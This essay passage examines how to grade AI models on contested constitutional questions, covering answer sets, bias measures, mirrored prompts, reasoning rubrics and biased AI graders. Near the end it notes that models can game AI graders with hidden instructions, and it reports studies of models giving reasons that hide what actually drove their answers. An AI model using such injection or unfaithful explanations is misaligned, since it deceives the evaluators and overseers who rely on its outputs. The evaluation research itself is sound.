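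The eight models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Counting every viewpoint that at least one model covered raised the figure to only 0.69. On whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, and the other seven models covered none.

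Those models date mostly from early 2025. For three newer ones, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated the responses to the 15 political questions. This method had ranked the original models much as people did. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest of all 11 models.

A slightly later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, presented both sides more often than any other model in the *Washington Post*'s test. The versions and methods differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that presenting "both sides" can leave out a lot. On the political questions, the researchers found 9.6 viewpoints on average.

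Coverage also seems to differ from neutrality. Among the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to look more slanted to Americans. The correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41, though seven models are too few to rule out chance.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that takes its viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit discussions. It splits people's comments into single claims and checks how many of the distinct claims a model's response covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. An official who tells a model that *Heller* was wrong may therefore hear less about why it might be right, so an examiner should ask each question both with and without a stated opinion.

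One peer reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' paper objected that the method mostly ignores how common each view is. That may be an advantage for a legal test, because a good argument can have few supporters.

A model can also inflate its coverage by listing more views, including indefensible ones. If a question has two defensible answers and a model gives both along with two indefensible ones, its coverage is 100%, but only half of its answers are defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore says examiners should check that the views are valid and count paraphrases of one position only once. The paper also points out that any such score depends on who judged which views were defensible and how those judges handled their disagreements.

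### Where the set ends

In *Pure Theory of Law*, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen compares a legal norm to a frame that several decisions may fit inside, all of them lawful. For Kelsen, legal scholars can work out which decisions fit, but choosing among them is an act of will, much like making a law. Dworkin would reply that one of those decisions is the right one. An examiner who uses answer sets can leave that argument unsettled but needs to know which answers fall outside the frame.

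Courts have had to draw similar lines, for example in habeas corpus cases, where a prisoner convicted in a state court asks a federal court for release. A 1996 statute limits the federal court's power to grant it when a state court has already rejected the prisoner's claim. In *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a federal court may not intervene if "fair-minded jurists could disagree" about whether the state court was correct. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Habeas Review* (2011) quotes the Court's explanation that the standard is hard to meet "because it was meant to be".

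The disagreement has to be about whether the state court's decision conflicts with the Supreme Court's precedents, not about whether those precedents are right. The more general a rule is, the more leeway courts have in applying it. An examiner using this approach would therefore accept many answers about a phrase such as "equal protection" and few about the minimum age of a president.

Judges don't always agree about when disagreement is fair-minded. In *Shinn v. Kayer*, a federal appeals court granted relief to an Arizona prisoner, which it could do only if the state court's error was beyond fair-minded dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court (2020) reversed because it saw "ample room for reasonable disagreement".

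Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 lets judges punish lawyers for frivolous arguments, but it permits a "nonfrivolous argument for extending, modifying, or reversing existing law", according to the text reprinted in American Inns of Court's *Frivolous Lawsuits* (2013). A lawyer may therefore argue that a precedent is wrong.

This line can also be hard to see. In *Hunter v. Earthgrains Co. Bakery*, as summarized by Lexplug, a trial judge punished a lawyer for taking a position that conflicted with the regional appeals court's precedent. The appeals court lifted the punishment. Most other appeals courts had accepted the lawyer's position, and the Supreme Court had since largely adopted it.

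A third standard protects officials from paying damages unless they violated "clearly established" law. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), police had brought journalists into a family's home. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, but that the law hadn't been clear in 1992, when the officers did it. Judges had disagreed since then, and the Court thought it unfair to make officers pay for "picking the losing side of the controversy". An examiner could be equally lenient with models and date every question, so that a model isn't penalized if a later ruling contradicts its answer.

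The habeas standard and Rule 11 give different results when a model answers that the Second Amendment does not protect a private right to keep a handgun at home.

- Under the habeas standard, the answer is outside the set. *Heller* held the opposite, and no fair-minded jurist could think that the answer is consistent with it.
- Under Rule 11, the answer is inside the set. Four justices took that side in 2008, so a lawyer can hardly be frivolous for arguing that the Court should overrule *Heller*.

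Before *Heller*, both standards would probably have admitted both answers. Since the decision, the habeas standard has admitted only the majority's, so an examiner who adopts it has to treat the Court's answer as the correct one wherever the Court has ruled directly. Rule 11 still admits the dissenters' answer, but it also admits arguments that almost every judge would reject. The habeas standard limits federal interference with state courts, and Rule 11 is meant to leave lawyers free to try new arguments, so neither was written for grading.

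### From "off the wall" to "on the wall"

The boundary of what counts as defensible also moves. In a 2012 essay in *The Atlantic*, the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin described how a legal argument can go from "off the wall", when well-trained lawyers think it is plainly wrong, to "on the wall", when they take it seriously. His example was the challenge to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, which required most Americans to have insurance or pay a penalty.

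The challengers argued that Congress's power to regulate commerce covers what people do, not their decision to do nothing, so Congress couldn't use it to make people buy insurance. Most constitutional scholars at first thought the argument was weak. In Balkin's account, it became respectable because people and institutions with reputations to lose were willing to support it. The law professor Randy Barnett developed the argument, Republican politicians and state officials took it up, and federal judges began to accept it. Balkin emphasizes the support of a major political party.

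In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices agreed with the challengers about the commerce power. Chief Justice Roberts still joined the four liberals in upholding the requirement as a tax. A model that had made the challengers' argument in early 2010 could have lost a point for an answer that a majority of the Court accepted two years later.

If Balkin is right, an argument is defensible partly because a political party defends it, so a list of defensible answers may not keep politics out of the test. Bad arguments can also become respectable this way. If a party's leaders, friendly professors and a few judges began to say that a state may ignore federal court orders, the case for including that answer in the list would grow stronger.

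### Who may widen the set?

An examiner who decides case by case which answers are defensible has as much power over the answer key as one who picks the verdicts. A fixed rule limits that power, but the accepted answers still depend on which rule is chosen. The table applies some possible rules to the claim that the commerce power doesn't let Congress require people to buy insurance.

| The answer enters the set when | Date |
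|---|---|
| Any federal judge adopts it | December 2010, when a trial judge in Virginia did |
| A federal appeals court adopts it | August 2011, when an appeals court in Atlanta did |
| Judges appointed by presidents of both parties adopt it | August 2011, in the same decision |
| The Supreme Court adopts it | June 2012 |

The first rule lets one eccentric judge change the test, and the last one makes the Supreme Court's rulings the answer key again. Requiring judges from both parties seems a reasonable compromise. That rule would have accepted this answer ten months before the Court ruled, and a president couldn't widen the set of accepted answers just by appointing loyal judges.

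A balanced panel could also decide which answers are defensible. It would accept any answer that at least 30% of either camp gives, so it would look at the larger of the two camps' levels of support instead of the smaller, which it used to choose a single correct answer. In the invented votes from the last section, seven of ten liberals think the Second Amendment doesn't protect keeping a handgun at home, so the panel would accept that answer. Only one panelist thinks a state may ignore a federal court order, so the panel would reject that answer, but it would accept it if two more members of that panelist's camp changed their minds.

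Developers would have every reason to ask for additions, because when the examiner accepts any answer in the set, a larger set can never lower a model's score. The examiner therefore also needs a way to remove answers, such as a defense of the racial segregation that the Court upheld in *Plessy*, which no serious lawyer now defends. For the short list of basic questions that a panel can't easily veto, adding answers could be just as hard.

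### The sample test under answer sets

In the table below, a response that states both positions earns the point as long as both are in the set.

| Marking rule | Majority-siding | Dissent-siding | Both-sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one answer, with the set drawn by Rule 11 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Any one answer, with the set drawn by the habeas standard | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Every answer in the Rule 11 set | 80 | 80 | 100 |

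Under the first rule, no model fails for taking a side in a live dispute, which is what critics of the Court key want. But an agency that looks only at the scores can't tell the three models apart. It could unknowingly buy a model that always takes the conservative side or one that always takes the liberal side. Both models fail under the third rule, even though each gave a defensible answer to every question.

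The examiner can keep the first rule and publish a separate measure of direction:

*D* = (*C* − *L*) / *N*,

where *C* is the number of disputes in which the model gives the conservative verdict, *L* is the number in which it gives the liberal verdict, and *N* is the number of disputes. The majority-siding model gets (20 − 0)/20 = +1, the dissent-siding model gets −1, and the both-sides model gets 0. A model that sides with the conservatives 14 times and the liberals six times gets +0.4.

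A model can score 0 by never choosing a side or by choosing each side ten times, so the examiner should also report how many verdicts it gave. Small values don't mean much with only 20 disputes. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 0.5 or above, or -0.5 or below, about 4% of the time.

Even a score of +1 doesn't prove partisanship. The majority in the sample test is always conservative, so a model that follows the Court, or reproduces its rulings from training data, will score +1 even if it has no bias toward conservative policies. A model that consistently applies originalism might also score high because of that method.

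An examiner can tell some of these explanations apart by adding disputes in which the Court's majority took the liberal side, such as birthright citizenship. A model that follows the Court would answer those differently from a model that follows the conservative side. Disputes that divide originalists from one another would help to show whether a model is following an interpretive method or a party.

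### What mirrored prompts can catch

A model may give defensible verdicts and still treat people differently according to their politics. For example, it might write a careful brief when asked for the best case for the *Heller* majority, but only a few bullet points and a warning about gun violence or government tyranny when asked for the best case for the dissent. Both replies would pass if graded against a set of defensible answers.

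Companies test for this by giving a model similar requests from opposite political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an argument for Republican health policy, and the other for Democratic health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether each response acknowledged opposing views.

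| Model, 2025 | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

An Anthropic model judged Anthropic's products, although two competitors scored slightly higher. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

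The companies' models weren't tested under identical conditions either. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts covering 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored each response from 0 (unbiased) to 1, looking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

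The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Angry liberal prompts made the models more biased than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how the model handles a political question. The *Washington Post* used different questions and very short answers, and got a much less favorable result for the later GPT-5.5. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

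Mirrored prompts also miss some problems. The majority-siding model might write equally good briefs for both sides of *Heller* and score perfectly for even-handedness, then take the conservative side whenever asked for its verdict. A model that misstated the law equally badly in both briefs could also score well. An agency would learn more by using an answer set, the measure of direction and mirrored prompts together than by using any one of them alone.

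### When the agent has to act

A chatbot can describe two defensible answers without choosing between them, but an AI agent may have to act on one. Suppose an agent at a benefits office has to decide whether the Constitution entitles someone to a hearing before their payments end, in a kind of case that no court has decided. The agent has to either send the next payment on Friday or withhold it.

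Kolt and colleagues expect agents to face situations where the law gives incomplete guidance, and suggest that the agents use lawyers' methods, such as comparing the facts with those of earlier cases. Sometimes more than one answer will still be defensible. If each copy of the agent then chooses separately, two people with identical cases may get different results. If the developer makes every copy choose the same way, a private company has settled a constitutional dispute for everyone the agency serves.

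On Kelsen's account, choosing among the defensible answers is a choice rather than a legal finding. In a government, that choice should belong to an official whom voters or courts can hold responsible. The agent can refer the case to that official and meanwhile take the course that is easier to undo. Here, that probably means continuing the payments, since the agency can recover an overpayment more easily than the recipient can get back a lost apartment.

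Deferring to officials is dangerous if the agent uses Rule 11 to decide which questions are open, because a president's lawyers can nearly always produce a nonfrivolous argument. An agent that accepted every such argument as permission would be close to the "AI henchman" that O'Keefe and colleagues fear. Rule 11's generous standard suits questions about what the Constitution means, where a model should be free to agree with a dissent. For deciding how to act, the agent needs a standard closer to the habeas one, which leaves to officials only the questions that binding precedent has not settled.

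## Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

A model can earn a point from an acceptable-answer set by guessing. An examiner can test whether the model understands the dispute by asking for an essay and marking it with a reasoning rubric, which gives points for the quality of the legal analysis and none for the verdict. Two models that disagree about *Heller* can then earn the same score.

### How bar examiners mark essays

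Bar exams already give a lot of weight to reasoning. The State Bar of California's *Exam Content Instructions by Question Type* warns candidates that an essay containing only conclusions will earn "little or no credit". Candidates should reason "from the premises you adopt to a sound conclusion", which leaves some room for people who start from different premises.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes essay questions for many states and trains their graders. In *13 Best Practices for Grading Essays and Performance Tests*, Olson (2019) advises graders that a candidate who states the correct rule and applies it cogently "should get substantial credit" even if the conclusion is wrong. Olson suggests treating each paper as an empty bucket and looking for points to put in it, because graders find it easier to be consistent about what earns credit than about everything that might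 lose it.

A bar candidate who reaches the wrong conclusion still loses some credit, because most bar questions have an expected answer and a candidate who misses it has usually made a mistake along the way. In an unsettled constitutional dispute, a different conclusion isn't evidence of a mistake, so the examiner has to leave the verdict out of the mark completely.

German exam law comes closer to that. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal essays, explains that German examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, though they can give a weak argument fewer points than a strong one. They also may not penalize the same error twice, so if a candidate gets an early step wrong, the examiner judges the later steps by whether they follow from it.

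Even so, the same essay can get very different marks. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German mock exam with 15 or 16 graders per paper, the highest and lowest grades for a paper differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. A written scheme narrowed the spread in another German mock exam, from 5.25 points among graders without one to 2.94 among graders who had one.

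States differ in how much graders may rely on an overall impression. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel has graders score an essay's overall quality, not only the number of points it covers. NCBE's new exam, due to start in July 2026, uses a rubric for each question. Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker (2024) explain that graders also get sample answers illustrating different ways to earn points. Two people grade every response separately, and if their scores are too far apart, they discuss the difference or a senior grader decides. For NCBE's *NextGen UBE Beta Test* (2026), 140 graders scored 64,346 responses this way. NCBE left the agreement rates for a later technical report.

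A detailed rubric seems safer than an overall impression for grading a constitutional test. Nagl objects that nobody can check marks based only on impression, and a grader who dislikes a conclusion could easily let that affect the marks.

### A rubric with five parts

A short rubric for disputed questions could have five parts, each worth 0.2 of a point, with 0.1 for a partial success:

1. Issue: the essay identifies the legal question that decides the case.
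2. Authority: it states the relevant text and precedents correctly.
3. Application: it explains how they apply to these facts.
4. Opposing argument: it answers the strongest argument for the other side.
5. Uncertainty: it says how confident a reader should be in the result.

Coan and Surden's Third Amendment example is a good test case. They asked two models from 2024 whether the amendment bars the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's house without permission. GPT-4o said no, because a governor isn't a soldier, but added that other laws probably would. Claude 3 Opus said yes. It acknowledged that the text mentions only soldiers, but claimed that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government". It also described the British Quartering Acts, which had let soldiers live in colonists' houses, and appealed to the amendment's purpose.

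Coan and Surden don't consider either answer incorrect in any straightforward sense. A grader using the rubric might mark them like this:

| Part | GPT-4o: the governor isn't covered | Claude 3 Opus: the governor is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | 0.2: sees that the answer depends on who is a soldier | 0.2: sees the same question |
| Authority | 0.2: summarizes the amendment correctly | 0.1: gives useful history, but cites no case for its broad reading |
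| Application | 0.1: asserts that a governor isn't a soldier, with no explanation | 0.1: appeals to the amendment's purpose, but barely discusses governors |
| Opposing argument | 0 | 0.1: admits that the text refers to soldiers |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Another grader could reasonably change a mark or two, but both answers lose points for faults unrelated to the side they took. Neither mentions that Colorado's governor is commander in chief of the state's military forces, which is probably the best fact for arguing that the amendment applies. The question didn't ask for counterarguments or a level of confidence, so models given the rubric would probably score higher.

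A grader needs to know the law to award the authority mark correctly. In *Engblom v. Carey* (1982), a federal appeals court held that members of the National Guard count as soldiers. In 2015, a federal trial judge in Nevada held that city police officers don't. Claude's claim about "any agent of the government" therefore seems to misdescribe the cases, but it sounds learned, and a grader who didn't check might have given it full marks.

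### How closely AI graders match human ones

Hiring lawyers to read thousands of essays is expensive, so an agency would probably use AI graders. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested such graders on answers to University of Zurich law exams. Three legal experts separately scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, and two experts typically differed by almost two points.

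Fan and colleagues then left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or a panel of three AI judges came closer to the other two experts' average score. The panel came closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out. The panel's score was the lowest of its three judges' scores, which reduced the effect of generous judges.

Newer projects report similar levels of agreement. *LexRubric* (2026) covers Chinese legal consultations and exams, and *BenGER* (2026) covers German case problems. Nagl also lists Legal Research Bench, which is a set of American research questions, and a study of 205 student exams from four American law school courses. In the table, *r* is a correlation and *κ* is Cohen's kappa.

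| Project | AI graders compared with people | People compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *LexRubric* | 79% of rubric items, *κ* = 0.59 | Not reported |
| *BenGER* | *r* = 0.76 | Reliability of one grader: 0.63 |
| Legal Research Bench | *κ* = 0.71–0.73 | *κ* = 0.64 |
| American law school exams | *r* = 0.78–0.93, with the professor's rubric | One regraded question only |

High agreement with human graders doesn't show that AI graders are better than people. Nagl points out that researchers often compare the AI with the average or majority of several people, but compare those people with each other individually. An average is less erratic than one person's marks, so it is easier to agree with. A high correlation can also hide a consistent error. If an AI gave every essay three points too many, the correlation would still be perfect.

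These projects also don't show that AI graders can ignore a verdict, because many of the schemes give points for the correct one. One of the ten parts of *BenGER*'s rubric is whether the result is correct. Under the Thai bar's rules, an essay with good reasoning gets 7 or 8 points out of 10 if it reaches the expected answer and 2 to 4 if it doesn't. An examiner who borrowed either scheme would again be using an answer key.

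A grader can also end up marking the verdict when it compares a response with a model answer. Fan and colleagues tuned their AI judges to check how well a response follows the structure of the professor's answer. If the professor's answer on *Heller* followed Justice Stevens's dissent, an essay structured like Justice Scalia's majority opinion would seem to omit most of what the AI judge was tuned to check for.

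Nagl found no study that tests whether an AI grader gives proper credit to a defensible answer its rubric doesn't cover. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It had three trained examiners and 26 AI models grade 15 Thai bar exam answers. The examiners disagreed about candidates who reached the right answer without citing the decisive section of the law, because the marking rules didn't cover that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the AI graders, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's view.

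That disagreement was about company law, not politics. But researchers often choose an AI grader because it agrees with most of the human experts. If most of the experts on a constitutional test were liberal, this method could select a grader that judges arguments the way they do.

### Graders who like the conclusion

People tend to be less critical of arguments for things they already believe. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method went with which result. Each group still found the study that supported its own view more convincing and better conducted.

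People also judge plain logic partly by whether they believe the conclusion. *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports experiments in which people judged whether conclusions followed from the statements before them. They accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

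Neither experiment tested lawyers marking essays. Experienced judges resisted political cues in Kahan and colleagues' experiment, so they may do better than students, at least outside constitutional disputes.

AI graders may share a bias even when they come from different companies. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through political role-play and had three AI judges rate the values in the responses. They chose the judges to cover a range of politics: Grok 4.1 was the furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini the furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. The judges agreed very closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91.

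To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan also wrote three control responses. On a scale from −100 (completely right-leaning) to +100 (completely left-leaning), the average scores were:

- +50.1 for the left-leaning response,
- +15.5 for the balanced response, and
- −62.3 for the right-leaning response.

The judges placed the balanced response left of zero, and the right-leaning one more than twice as far from it as the left-leaning one. Khetan and Khetan write that the judges "strongly penalize" right-leaning responses. That seems too strong, because a score of −62.3 on this scale indicates political direction, not quality. The judges also scored only one response of each kind, and the right-leaning one may simply have been more forceful.

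Agreement among the judges still doesn't prove that they are fair, because judges that all misplace the center by the same amount will agree perfectly. The judges' political range was also narrower than it sounds. On Khetan and Khetan's own benchmark, which they used to place the judges, seven of the eight models tested leaned left, and the average for the eighth, Grok, was too close to zero to count as a clear lean.

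### Keeping the verdict out of the mark

Hiding the verdict from the grader takes more than deleting the last sentence, because the argument usually reveals it. The AI graders in *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on Brazilian exams for judges, don't know which model wrote a response. This makes it harder for them to favor a company's products, but they still see which side the response takes.

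Hiding the verdict works better for some parts of the rubric. A grader can check whether an essay describes *Heller* correctly by reading only the paragraph about *Heller*, so the examiner could have separate graders mark the issue and authority parts from extracts. Graders need the whole argument to mark the other three parts, so using extracts would protect at most 0.4 of each point from a grader's politics.

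The examiner could also require every essay to make the best case for both sides. A grader who favored conservative arguments would then prefer the conservative half of every model's essay, so no model would lose marks just for taking a side. The grader's politics could still affect the marks if some models argued the conservative side better and others the liberal side.

An examiner can test a grader for bias with paired essays. Suppose a city bans protests within 100 feet of a building. One essay argues that the ban violates the free speech of people protesting outside an abortion clinic, and the other makes the same argument, word for word, for people protesting outside a gun shop. The law and the reasoning are the same, so a fair grader should give both essays the same mark. If a grader scores the gun shop essays 0.1 higher on average over many pairs, that difference measures the bias,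 and the examiner can retrain or replace the grader. Nagl recommends this kind of check for AI graders, with the permitted change in score set beforehand.

A third remedy is to have one grader from each camp mark every essay and average their marks. Suppose the conservative grader takes *x* off each essay that reaches a liberal conclusion, and the liberal grader takes *y* off each essay that reaches a conservative one. Averaging leaves a gap of |*x* − *y*| / 2 between equally good essays with opposite conclusions. Equal biases cancel, but if only one grader is biased, half the bias remains. Sending large disagreements to a senior grader, as bar examiners do, would bring back the problem of the tie-breaker's politics.

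AI graders from opposite camps may also be hard to find if nearly all available models lean the same way. An examiner could instruct one model to grade as a conservative and another as a liberal, but would then need the paired essays to check whether the instructions worked.

### Good arguments for unlawful acts

Lawyers can write well-organized arguments for terrible things. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers wrote a long memo defining torture so narrowly that the definition left out many brutal interrogation methods. They also argued that Congress could not limit the president's power to order interrogations in wartime. The department withdrew the memo in 2004.

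Some of the memo's faults would have lost marks under the rubric. It never mentioned *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 decision that is the leading precedent on whether a president can act against the will of Congress. That omission should lose it marks for authority and for the opposing argument. But a more careful lawyer could have discussed *Youngstown*, found a clever way around it and earned most of the marks for the same advice.

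An AI grader may miss serious errors. Nagl describes a Polish study in which models wrote three judgments for an exam to join a public procurement appeals board. The official committee gave them 8 to 37 points out of 100 and failed all three for fundamental errors. An AI grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90.

Nagl suggests deciding in advance which errors are serious enough to lower the whole grade. On a constitutional test, the examiner could give zero to any essay that recommends disobeying a court order or misstates a binding precedent. The examiner should also keep grading settled questions by the verdict, so that even a brilliant essay arguing that a state may ignore federal court orders earns nothing.

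Models can also get marks without much reasoning. Their training data probably includes both the majority opinion and the dissents in *Heller*, so they could paraphrase either. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Constructed Response Guide* (2025) warns bar candidates that they will get no credit for copying so much of the exam materials that their answer doesn't show understanding. An examiner could make copying less useful by inventing a new statute and new facts for each question. Models could also cheat by hiding instructions to the grader in their answers. In one study Nagl cites, hidden instructions influenced AI graders in 56.9% of attempts.

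### Stated reasons and real ones

A model's essay may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions on which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on the next question, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

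Models that write out their reasoning before answering do this too. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently. But a model that chose the conservative side because of its politics could write an essay about original meaning and never mention politics.

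Judges' opinions are often incomplete too, as O'Keefe and colleagues noted, but they are still useful because other lawyers can check whether the reasons support the result. Graders can use a reasoning rubric to check the same thing in a model's answer, but their scores can't show that the model will reason the same way next time.

An examiner can learn more by changing the facts. If a model argues in its essay that a ban on protests is invalid because it covers a public sidewalk, its answer should change when the protest moves to private land, but not when only the protesters' cause changes. A model that defends free speech for one cause and public order for another, on otherwise identical facts, is probably not following the principle in its essay.

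Even a model whose stated reasons are its real ones may not act on them, as in Bugaud's surveillance tests, or stick to them after a counterargument, as in Coan and Surden's. A model that is very good at arguing both sides might also be very good at justifying whatever its supervisor wants. An agency that wants help drafting legal memos should care a lot about how well a model argues. To evaluate an agent that can freeze bank accounts, the agency needs to give it unlawful orders in a safe setting and see what it does.

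### The sample test under a reasoning rubric

Suppose all three sample models write strong essays on the 20 disputes, and fair graders give each essay 0.9 of a point. Each model scores 80 + (20 × 0.9) = 98 and passes. The standard on settled law also stays at the 90% the examiner set, because a model with 18 points from the essays must answer 72 of the 80 settled questions correctly to pass.

Now suppose the graders are biased and take *d* off every essay on the side they dislike. The disfavored model scores 98 − 20*d*.

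| Taken off each disfavored essay | Disfavored model's score | Settled questions it can miss and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 94 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 89 | It cannot pass |

A model with a perfect record on settled law would fail only if the graders took more than 0.4 off each essay, nearly half of what the essay deserved. Under a Court key, the same model loses the whole point each time. A smaller bias still matters for a model that makes mistakes. If *d* is 0.2, the disfavored model can miss only four settled questions, while the favored one can miss eight.

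This protection depends on the essays being good. If the models wrote answers like the two about the Third Amendment, each worth 0.5, they would score exactly 90. Any bias would then cause the disfavored model to fail.

Ordinary disagreement between graders is less of a threat than consistent bias against one side. Fan and colleagues' experts differed by about 0.2 of the available marks on a typical answer. If those differences are random, they mostly cancel out over 20 essays, and two graders' totals will usually be within a point or two of each other. But if a grader takes 0.2 off every essay on one side, a model that takes that side in all 20 essays loses four points.
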